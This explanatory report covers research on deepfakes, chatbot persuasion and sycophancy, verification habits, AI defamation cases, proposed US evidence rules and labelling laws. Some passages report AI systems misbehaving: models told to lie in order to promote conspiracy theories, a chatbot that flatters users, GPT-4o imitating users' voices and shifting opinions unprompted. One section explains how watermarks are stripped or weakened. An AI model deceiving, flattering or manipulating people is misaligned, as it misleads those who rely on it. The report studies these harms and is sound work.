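A fake video can also make people think less of someone without convincing them that it is real. For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers and three colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over a week in 2021. Some watched a genuine political speech, while others watched a deepfake in which the American politician Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who stormed the US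 Capitol, or one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, attacked immigrants.

According to Petrova, viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of the politicians still fell. They fell most among the politicians' own supporters. In the United States, seeing the video twice lowered viewers' opinions further, although it did not make the video more believable. The deepfakes did not change viewers' opinions on the issues, such as whether the riot was justified.

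Immediately after the video, some participants saw a fact-check that refuted its false statements one by one. The fact-check made them less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the politician's reputation. A general warning before the video, with tips on spotting false news, had almost no effect. By the end of the week, most of the damage had faded, with or without a fact-check. That is reassuring about a single clip, but voters in a real campaign might see the same clip many times.

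Dan, whose fake scandal videos harmed a politician although text versions did not, found that a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage and in some cases removed it. This is hard to reconcile with the results for Pelosi and Buma. They may differ because Dan's politician was fictitious, so participants had no earlier opinion of him. A fact-check would then have removed their only reason to dislike him. Pelosi's and Buma's supporters had watched someone they knew and liked say something repellent, and a correction may do less to remove that impression. Researchers could test this by using the same scandal and fact-check with a familiar politician and an invented one.

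Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, compared a deepfake with two simpler kinds of fake. In spring 2023, 802 Austrians saw one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The genuine post showed her talking about the importance of Christianity in Europe. In the others, the caption falsely claimed that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One of these used the genuine clip, another a crude edit that spliced in her words from other interviews, and the third a deepfake in which an impersonator supplied her voice. Participants answered on seven-point scales:

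| Post | Credibility | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, true caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Crude edit | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The deepfake was the least credible of the four posts, yet people who saw it believed the false claim more, and thought less of von der Leyen, than people who saw the genuine post. The crude edit also raised belief in the claim. The published text gives the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but the reported differences between groups show that it must have been 2.73.

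Weikmann and colleagues conclude that hearing and seeing a falsehood can shape beliefs even when a video is not credible. Their figures are weaker evidence that the video itself mattered, because all three fake posts had the same false caption and the differences between them in belief and integrity could have been due to chance. People who saw the deepfake rated their belief, on average, almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, so it left them more undecided than convinced. Participants received no warning, so the experiment shows the effect of a video people doubted, not one they knew was fake.

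### Whether text has the same effect

Psychologists found this pattern in written information long before deepfakes existed. They call it continued influence, where information keeps affecting people's judgement after they learn it is false. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment. Participants read 10 to 15 statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests that someone had stored flammable liquids carelessly, and a later one corrects it. When researchers then ask about the fire, participants still use the liquids to explain it, even when they remember the correction and even when researchers warned them in advance that false information tends to persist.

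*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that a correction usually makes people rely less on false information, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read it. The same happened with the fake confession and the fake witness. The warehouse fire is also fictional, so some of the doubts about Carter apply to the older research too.

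*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Participants read a misleading article, written by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The article made people agree more with the theory, whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author.

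The researchers tried several ways to reduce the article's influence. Some participants saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes. Others first read a passage explaining why AI systems can be biased and invent evidence. In the second experiment, some read a correction afterwards, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and described criticisms of the theory. The published test statistics make it possible to estimate how much of the article's effect remained, and to set this beside the deepfakes:

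| Material | What people learned | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | General warning | 42% |
| Deepfake confession | Specific warning | 37% |
| Deepfake witness | Specific warning and her fraud convictions | About 50% |
| AI-written article | ChatGPT's disclaimer | About 90% |
| AI-written article | Why AI is unreliable | About 90%, then 70% |
| AI-written article | Correction of the content | 57% |
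| AI-written article | Why AI is unreliable, and the correction | 24% |

The two figures for the passage about AI come from the first and second experiments. Neither reduction was statistically significant, although the passage made people trust AI less in general. The correction reduced the article's influence, but only the passage and the correction together reduced it enough that what remained could have been due to chance.

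These shares do not support the idea that people find video uniquely hard to disregard. They also do not show that text is harder to disregard than video, because the two differed in content. The confession was a claim about what one man did, while the article argued for an economic theory, and readers may have found some of its arguments convincing on their merits.

Warnings can also fail when people discuss their own lives with a chatbot. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* describes an experiment in which 2,610 people each talked about a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them.

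In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a banner above the chat told some participants only that they were talking to an AI. For others, it disclosed the chatbot's flattery, or both the flattery and its possible impact. The two more explicit banners made the chatbot seem less objective but had little effect on how far people accepted its advice. Nobody had shown that the advice was false, so the parallel with a video people know is fake is only partial. But the dilemmas were real, so a fictional setting cannot explain why the warnings had so little effect.

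These experiments are evidence against the view that people treat AI claims as hearsay, since people who did would drop a claim on learning that it had no trustworthy origin. The results are consistent with the realism heuristic but can be explained without it, because written claims also persist without lifelike pictures or sound.

To find out whether video adds anything, researchers would have to present the same false accusation as a video and as a text, each with and without a warning, and compare all four groups with people who saw neither. None of these studies did. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of deepfakes and found that many did not compare them with other media, such as written misinformation. It describes a similar problem in older research that used doctored photographs to give people false memories of a childhood balloon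 ride. When other researchers compared photographs with written stories, the photographs were no better at creating them.

Dan came closest to comparing how much fake video and fake text still influence people after a fact-check. But the fake texts did the politician no substantial harm, so there was little for a fact-check to undo. Hameleers and van der Meer found that fact-checks lowered belief by similar amounts in text, images and video, but that does not show how much each version still influenced people's judgement of those involved.

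Spearing, Norgard and colleagues calculated that they needed 250 people in each group to detect a small difference in how well a warning worked. At that group size, the missing study would need 1,250 people for five groups, or 1,500 with a sixth group who only heard that a fake accusation existed. Asking participants again a week later would show whether people forget a known fake faster when it is text or when it is video.

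## How people act on chatbot answers, and how courts classify them

If Ana treated her chatbot's answer about vinegar as hearsay, she would look for its source, compare the answer with another source and give it less weight than what she already knew about strep throat. If she treated it as authoritative, she would gargle without looking further. Researchers cannot tell from ratings of belief which of these people do, so they have to watch people's behaviour. Judges have begun to rule on how a reasonable person would interpret a chatbot's answer.

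### Who checks an answer

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown beside an answer from a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. For example, the chatbot's answer to which non-primate animals first showed that they recognised themselves in a mirror was either bottlenose dolphins (right) or Asian elephants (wrong). Participants could question the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or go to any other site. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

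Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages (not chatbots or AI summaries) for all six questions, 63 opened none, and only 54 opened them for some questions but not others. Some of the 63 consulted another AI tool, but about 28% of all participants opened no outside source of any kind. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked, so they seem to have followed a habit instead of checking the answers that seemed doubtful.

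People who checked a chatbot's answer ran their own searches and hardly ever used its links, which made up about 1% of the ordinary pages they opened. Low rates of checking citations, such as the 9.77% that Ding and colleagues recorded, may therefore understate how often people verify an answer.

On the other hand, this experiment probably encouraged checking. Every question came with a search button, and participants knew the extension was recording them. Many people dropped out when they learned they would have to install it. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. That was a sensible way to remove people who were not trying, but it may also have removed some who trusted the chatbot.

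### Reliance with a search engine at hand

People relied heavily on the chatbot even though they could check its answers. The odds of a correct final answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance has odds of 1, and doubling those odds gives a 67% chance.

Opening more ordinary web pages did not detectably improve accuracy. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict. The elephant study, for instance, came five years after the dolphin study but is better known, and many pages wrongly call it the first. A search about strep throat would probably help more, since most medical sites agree on the treatment.

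Participants who used other AI tools more than average got more questions right, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than they usually did. The kind of person who consults several AI tools may be more accurate anyway, so this analysis gives little support to Yazan and colleagues' suggestion that people use other AI tools to verify answers.

The published estimates also show what made people more or less likely to adopt the chatbot's answer. In this table, 2.0 means the odds doubled and 0.5 would mean they halved. The first three rows give the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

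| What differed | Odds of adopting a right answer | Odds of adopting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | × 1.7 | × 2.0 |
| More familiarity with the topic | × 1.4 | × 1.5 |
| Question seemed harder for a chatbot | × 0.2 | × 0.2 |
| Warm tone instead of neutral | × 1.9 | × 2.1 |

Every factor in the table changed people's acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount. Trusting people accepted more of both and doubtful people accepted fewer, so neither trust nor doubt helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

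The second row fits poorly with the hearsay view. People who felt familiar with the topic were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answer, even when it was wrong, whereas people who treat an answer as hearsay should rely on it less when they know the subject. The wrong answers were common misconceptions, so they may have matched what people half remembered.

People who understood more chatbot terms and tools were more likely to end up with the right answer, perhaps because they judged the alternatives better. They did not check more often, and they were not detectably more likely to reject a wrong answer.

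The warm chatbot gave the same information as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people agree with wrong answers in particular, because only that effect was statistically significant. But the effect on right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed significance. When the researchers combined all the answers, the effect of warmth could have been due to chance. The experiment is modest evidence that a friendly tone increases agreement, but it does not show that the tone increases it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining their choices, and four of them said it counted against the chatbot.

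Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of whether people checked answers, and those with more trust were far less likely to open ordinary web pages. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to attitudes people already held, but they measured trust after the task. Someone who had looked up six answers and found three wrong would probably have trusted chatbots less by then, so checking may explain some of the difference in trust.

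The pattern is similar for medical questions. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which people with access to an AI system checked other sources less than people without it. Searching the web made the AI users more accurate, but overall they still did worse than the people without AI. Wrong answers also persuaded people in more recent experiments with the AI system Theta and with Jones and colleagues' AI advisor.

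In five experiments on false news that Yazan and colleagues cite, searching for more information made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. A person who checks a claim, as the hearsay view predicts, may still end up believing it.

### What people say they do

After the task, participants explained how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Thirty-three said they always checked, 115 said it depended on the answer, and 51 did not mention checking.

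According to the browser records, 82 people had opened ordinary pages for every question, so at least 49 of them checked more consistently than they claimed. Only 54 people had checked some answers and not others, so at least 61 of the 115 who described themselves as selective had opened ordinary pages either every time or never. A few of them may have been selective when using other AI tools, or may have decided that all six answers needed checking. Even so, surveys that ask people how they verify AI answers will probably overstate how carefully people choose which ones to check.

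How often people use chatbots is not a good measure of trust either. Of the 199 participants, 104 used them at least once a day. The correlation between use and trust was 0.334, so trust accounted for only about 11% of the variation in use. One participant attributed their trust to frequent use: "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". But more people volunteered that they distrusted chatbots by default (31) than that they trusted them (19). Anderl and colleagues found a related gap between people's general trust in a source and their ratings of its answers.

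### A reader who had been warned

In defamation cases, which concern published false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation, judges have had to consider how people understand chatbot answers. The best-known American decision is *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025. According to Inforrm, a media-law blog, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about guns. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost without a trial.

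The court gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, had seen several warnings about them while working, and concluded that the accusation was false before acting on it.

The second reason was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. A private person who sues for defamation usually has to prove at least negligence. A public figure, which the court considered Walters to be, has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The court found neither negligence nor actual malice. The third reason was that Walters could not show any damage for which the law would compensate him.

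Fault depends on what a company did and knew, not on what its readers believed. So a judge could have ruled for OpenAI even if they thought most users take ChatGPT's answers as fact.

The law professor Eugene Volokh had already argued that a warning should not have the effect the court gave it. In *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, a Volokh Conspiracy post from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, he imagines a gossip paper that prints a false accusation and labels it a rumour. Some readers believe it and stop doing business with the victim. The victim can sue the paper even if those readers were foolish to trust it. A newspaper cannot protect itself by adding that its report might be inaccurate, and under established American law a person who repeats a libel can be liable even if they say they don't believe it.

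Volokh's argument depends on the difference between reading a statement as a factual claim and being sure that it is true. Readers of a parody know that it makes no factual claim, while readers of a chatbot's summary know that it does and that it may be wrong. Volokh points out that AI companies advertise their chatbots as generally reliable, while admitting that they make errors. The companies do not present them as writers of fiction, which would be bad for business. A user who accepts a disclaimer also cannot waive the rights of a third person whom the chatbot defames.

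If Volokh is right, the first reason in *Walters* is weak, though the other two stand. Defamation law makes people liable for repeating a rumour because others may believe it, and has never relied on listeners to discount hearsay.

The experiments give the court's reasoning limited support. Riehl behaved like the 82 people who checked every answer, and the court had evidence of what he knew and did. But other judges could be wrong to infer from a disclaimer alone that users did not take an answer as fact, because disclaimers had little effect on belief in the experiments by Greussing and colleagues and by Spearing, Gile and colleagues.

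These results suggest that a warning on the screen is weak evidence of what the user believed. They don't prove the court wrong, because "reasonable reader" is a legal standard for how people ought to read, and an experimental average cannot replace it. Inforrm also doubts that courts will keep giving such warnings the same weight as people come to trust AI more and use it for professional decisions.

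### Claims about readers who did believe the answer

Other claimants say the harm went beyond a single sceptical reader. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that it said had falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. The company said customers had cancelled contracts as a result. If it could prove that, it would, unlike Walters, have readers who took the output as fact and acted on it.

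Google also failed to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported in July. The ruling did not decide whether Google was liable.

A German court held Google liable for false claims in its AI summaries, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reports that the summaries had linked two local publishers to scams. Google is contesting the decision. German and American defamation law differ considerably, so the ruling does not show how an American court would decide. But people may see an AI Overview without having chosen to consult an AI system, so it is harder to say that they knew what they were dealing with, as the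 Georgia court said of Riehl.

### A customer who was entitled to rely on a chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal viewed a chatbot user in nearly the opposite way. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the airline's bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline did not give the discount after travel, and it stated this on a page linked in the chatbot's reply.

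Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed the link, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

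Moffatt behaved like most people in the experiments, who seldom opened the links that came with an answer. His behaviour would also have been reasonable for someone who treats chatbot answers as hearsay and judges a claim by its source, because the answer was on the airline's own website and the airline was best placed to know about its refunds. ChatGPT had no comparable connection with Mark Walters.

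The two cases also raised different legal questions, so both decisions can be right. Moffatt had to show that it was reasonable to believe the chatbot, while the Georgia court asked how a reader would understand a statement about somebody else. The tribunal that decided Moffatt's case handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

Yazan and colleagues' data show no typical user on whom judges in later cases could base "the reasonable user." Some people opened ordinary web pages for every answer and others opened none, and neither group could tell which answers needed checking. A rule that expects people to check would suit the first group and leave the second without a remedy.

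### Why a machine's statement is usually not legal hearsay

Using a chatbot's answer as evidence in a trial raises another problem. American courts generally exclude hearsay because the jury cannot watch the person who made the statement, and the other side's lawyer cannot question that person about it. To get hearsay admitted, a party has to fit it into one of the rule's many exceptions.

The federal definition of hearsay covers only what a person asserts, so American courts have often held that a machine's output is not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a Google Earth image with a pin marking the place where border agents had arrested a man. The court held that the pin would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it. Because the program had placed it automatically from GPS coordinates, no person had asserted anything.

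When a court finds that a statement is not hearsay, it removes one obstacle to using that statement as evidence, so a machine's statement can face less scrutiny than the same statement from a person. This makes some sense for a pin on a map, because the other side can test the coordinates, but a chatbot's opinion is harder to test. A chatbot's answer may also repeat something a person said, and that person's statement could still be hearsay even if the chatbot's is not.

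Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, points out in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant committed the crime. If the officer were repeating another person's conclusion, the hearsay rule would generally apply. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts could then use the existing framework to decide which statements to admit, rather than excluding all AI evidence.

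By contrast, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), chair of the federal committee that drafts evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin could answer that this is a reason to exclude the evidence until someone shows it is reliable. The committee also wants someone to show that, but it compares an AI system with an expert witness, whose methods the judge must examine before the jury hears the opinion.

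### What Rule 707 would require

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, including those who use AI to reach their conclusions, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would cover such output.

Suppose Ana's infection gets worse and she sues a company that sells a vinegar gargle. An employee with no medical training testifies that a chatbot said the gargle could not have delayed her recovery. A doctor who gave that opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702. Under the committee's revised draft of Rule 707, the company would have to show that the chatbot's opinion:

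- would help the jury;
- rested on sufficient facts or data;
- came from reliable principles and methods; and
- applied those methods reliably to Ana's case.

The company would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the answer. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The company would also have to give Ana reasonable notice so that she could prepare a response.

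These conditions would be hard for a general-purpose chatbot to meet. Under the committee's draft note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether someone can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the company has not proved the method reliable. An expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing that its error rate is low.

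The draft note also recommends that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. The committee evidently worries that jurors will use the machine heuristic. Requiring proof of reliability before the jury hears the evidence is likely to be the stronger protection, because it does not depend on jurors heeding a warning.

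### Challenging a recording

The committee has drafted a separate rule, 901(c), for recordings that may be deepfakes. At present, a party that offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from somebody who recognises the voice is often enough.

Under the draft, a party who alleged that AI had fabricated a recording would first have to produce evidence that could support that finding. Calling the recording a deepfake would not be enough, which limits what a guilty person could gain from the liar's dividend. If the party met this requirement, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at this stage, because a good fake can fool that witness too. This is consistent with the detection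 experiments, in which people struggled to recognise synthetic voices.

Few federal judges have so far seen disputes over alleged deepfakes. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026, 15 said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The count excludes any fakes that nobody challenged.

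### The proposals in December 2026

Neither rule is in force. The original version of Rule 707 was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Furman writes that a few commentators saw no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad.

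In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to refer to artificial intelligence, but decided to consult technical experts before publishing the new version for comment. In June its parent committee agreed to leave the rule for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

The evidence committee met again in Boston on 15 October. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from an advocacy group, says that month's symposium was meant to decide whether the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. The senior committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according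 to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). Until the rules change, judges will have to use rules written for people and simpler machines to decide whether to admit a chatbot's conclusion repeated by a witness.

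## Where safeguards should go

A judge can keep a doubtful recording or a chatbot's conclusion from a jury, but nobody screens the messages in a family chat. Safeguards for people who receive such messages could target five things: the software that copies voices and faces, the chatbot's answer, the marks and labels on the result, the audience before it sees the claim, and the institutions that act on the claim. Each safeguard depends on an assumption about why people believe what they do, and some of those assumptions fit the experiments better than others.

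### Limits on copying a voice or face

Companies that sell voice and video generators can restrict whom their customers imitate. One method is a consent check, in which the speaker must read aloud a sentence the software has just chosen. The company compares the recording with the samples the customer uploaded. Someone who has only television clips of a doctor cannot supply the new sentence. A company can also block requests that name or show a public figure, or offer only preset voices.

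OpenAI chose preset voices for the spoken version of GPT-4o. According to the model's 2024 system card, actors recorded the voices, and a separate program compared the model's speech with the approved voice and ended the conversation if the two differed. OpenAI added this check because the model had occasionally imitated the user's voice.

These limits make the most sense if people treat recordings as evidence. Listeners rarely suspect a cloned voice unless someone asks them to look for fakes, and a staged confession kept at least a third of its effect after a warning. Preventing fakes should therefore protect people better than labelling them.

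Fallis's measure of evidence shows how much prevention could achieve. In the earlier example, Ana began with 10% confidence that the doctor had recommended vinegar, and a clip should have raised it only to 36%, because a false clip had a 10% chance of reaching her. If consent checks halved that chance to 5%, the same clip would justify about 53% confidence (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045)). Genuine recordings would become better evidence, even for people who had never heard of the checks. But the fakes that got through would also be more convincing, because listeners would have better reason to trust recordings.

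We can't easily tell how many fakes these limits prevent, because nobody can count the forgers who go elsewhere. A forger can run a freely available model at home, hire an impersonator, or use a voice cloned with one company's tool to read out another company's test sentence. The limits also don't cover false stories that need no fake, such as a genuine clip with a false caption or a written rumour. In some of the experiments, these misled people roughly as effectively as deepfakes did.

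Strict consent checks also burden honest users. People who have lost their speech to illness may want software to restore their old voice, but they can no longer read out a new sentence for the check. A film-maker who wants to recreate a dead politician's voice cannot ask the politician for consent. Exceptions for such cases would need human review, which is slower, and forgers could apply for them too.

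### Making the answer accurate

A chatbot's typed answer has no voice or face to protect, so the equivalent safeguard is to improve its content. Developers can train a model to be accurate, check that each reference supports the sentence beside it, and restrict attempts to persuade. This approach assumes that people treat chatbots as authorities and will accept much of what they read. Fairly good evidence supports this assumption. Many people check nothing, and those who do check seem to do so out of habit, not because an answer looks doubtful.

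*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy as a safeguard. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and across several models, debunking was not consistently more persuasive than promotion. People whose AI promoted the theory found the AI more informative and reported more trust in AI than people whose AI debunked it.

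When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became far less able to promote conspiracies. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. Later corrections also reversed the effect on people the AI had misled. These people passed on little of what they had heard. The conversations barely changed the mock social media posts they wrote, whereas debunking had a large positive effect on such posts.

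An accuracy rule probably works unusually well against conspiracy theories, because there is little true evidence for them. On tax or immigration, a model can argue for either side with true facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims made their models no more persuasive, so removing those claims might preserve most of their persuasive effect. A bank's chatbot could promote the worse of two funds by truthfully pointing out its lower commission. An instruction to be accurate protects people only if the chatbot's operator chooses to include it, which is a reason to train accuracy into the model itself.

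In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, popular chatbots mostly debunked known false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The AI summaries above search results did worse. People see those summaries without choosing to consult an AI, so a company that improved only its chatbot would miss many of the people who need accurate answers.

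Systems should also check references before showing an answer, because readers trust answers with references more but seldom open the references. These safeguards have drawbacks, including slower answers, more refusals, and giving a company the power to decide what counts as accurate. That power is a serious concern when the question involves a dispute between two parties, though a minor one when it is about strep throat.

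### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the dangers it tested for before releasing a model. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the categories in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that decides which abilities need special tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves this treatment for risks that meet five criteria:

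- plausible: someone can describe how the AI would cause the harm;
- measurable: tests can track the ability that leads to it;
- severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- net new: people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible remedy.

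OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but did not explain which ones it fails to meet. It argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would continue to prohibit the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigate influence operations, and support laws on provenance data.

Severity is the most obvious obstacle, because a lie that changes the result of a local election may do serious damage without killing anyone or costing billions. The last criterion is harder to judge. Corrections reversed the effect in Costello and colleagues' experiments, which supports OpenAI's case, but a correction that arrives after an election cannot change anyone's vote.

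*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collects reactions to the update. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, objected that persuasion could be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks a lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also found the company's argument unconvincing.

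An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn for anonymity, defended the decision. This researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is a vaguer risk than a biological attack and hard to evaluate before release.

The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a weaker defence than it may have seemed in April 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues have since measured how far conversations with particular models move people's opinions. A company could run the same test before releasing a model, although the test would not show how much harm the model would do outside a paid study.

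A ban on campaigning also covers only people who set out to persuade. In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o shifted opinions without being instructed to persuade. This would not have violated such a ban, so only testing the model could have revealed the effect. Removing persuasion from OpenAI's framework makes sense under the company's definition of severe harm, but it means the framework doesn't require testing for unintended influence.

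### How hidden marks differ from visible labels

Visible labels are for people to see or hear, while hidden marks are for software to read. The two main kinds of hidden marks are provenance data, which is a record attached to a file, and watermarks, which are patterns in the content itself.

To create provenance data, a camera or generator records what made the file and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hash and check the signature, so a forger cannot change the picture and keep a valid record. However, a forger can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and some apps remove it when people share a file. Most old photographs also never had a record, so a missing one proves little.

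A watermark is harder to remove because it survives some copying. Image generators can make tiny changes to many pixels, and voice generators can add patterns that people don't hear. Text has less room to hide a pattern. In one common method, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves before each new token, and the model slightly favours one half. A detector with the key counts the tokens from the favoured halves and calculates:

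z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

G is the number of favoured tokens and T is the total. About half the tokens in ordinary writing would be favoured, giving a z near zero. If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, z is 4.2, a score that fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked texts would reach by chance. If 13 of 20 are favoured, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked texts would score as high. A short answer about vinegar might therefore be too brief to identify, and rewording a long one would weaken its watermark.

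Neither kind of mark can establish that a claim is true. A signed camera file could help an honest politician answer a false charge of fakery, or stop a guilty one from making such a charge, but it would do nothing about a false caption. The marks also protect people only if someone checks them, whereas people only have to notice a visible label.

Visible labels rely on people discounting what AI has made, as the hearsay view predicts they will. The experiments support this prediction only weakly. Labels usually lower belief a little, for true and false claims alike, and they may make unlabelled falsehoods seem more credible. Hidden marks could improve labelling by letting a platform identify AI content automatically, but the platform would still have to decide what to tell its users.

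### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for marking and labelling AI output between providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally. Article 50 requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-made text, images, audio and video, and to make sure this content can be detected as AI-made. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics or health, unless a human has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility.

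The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). As the law firm Goodwin explains in its briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but didn't change the substance of the transparency duties. Those duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add hidden marks. That grace period has ended, so all of Article 50 now applies, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

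California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. It requires large providers to include hidden disclosures, offer users the option of a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from January 2027. China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, also cover text. They require visible labels on content that might mislead the public, and hidden labels in the file data. Platforms must check for the hidden labels.

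| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Text, images, audio and video |
| Visible labels | Deepfakes and some published text | If the user chooses one | Content that might mislead the public, including text |
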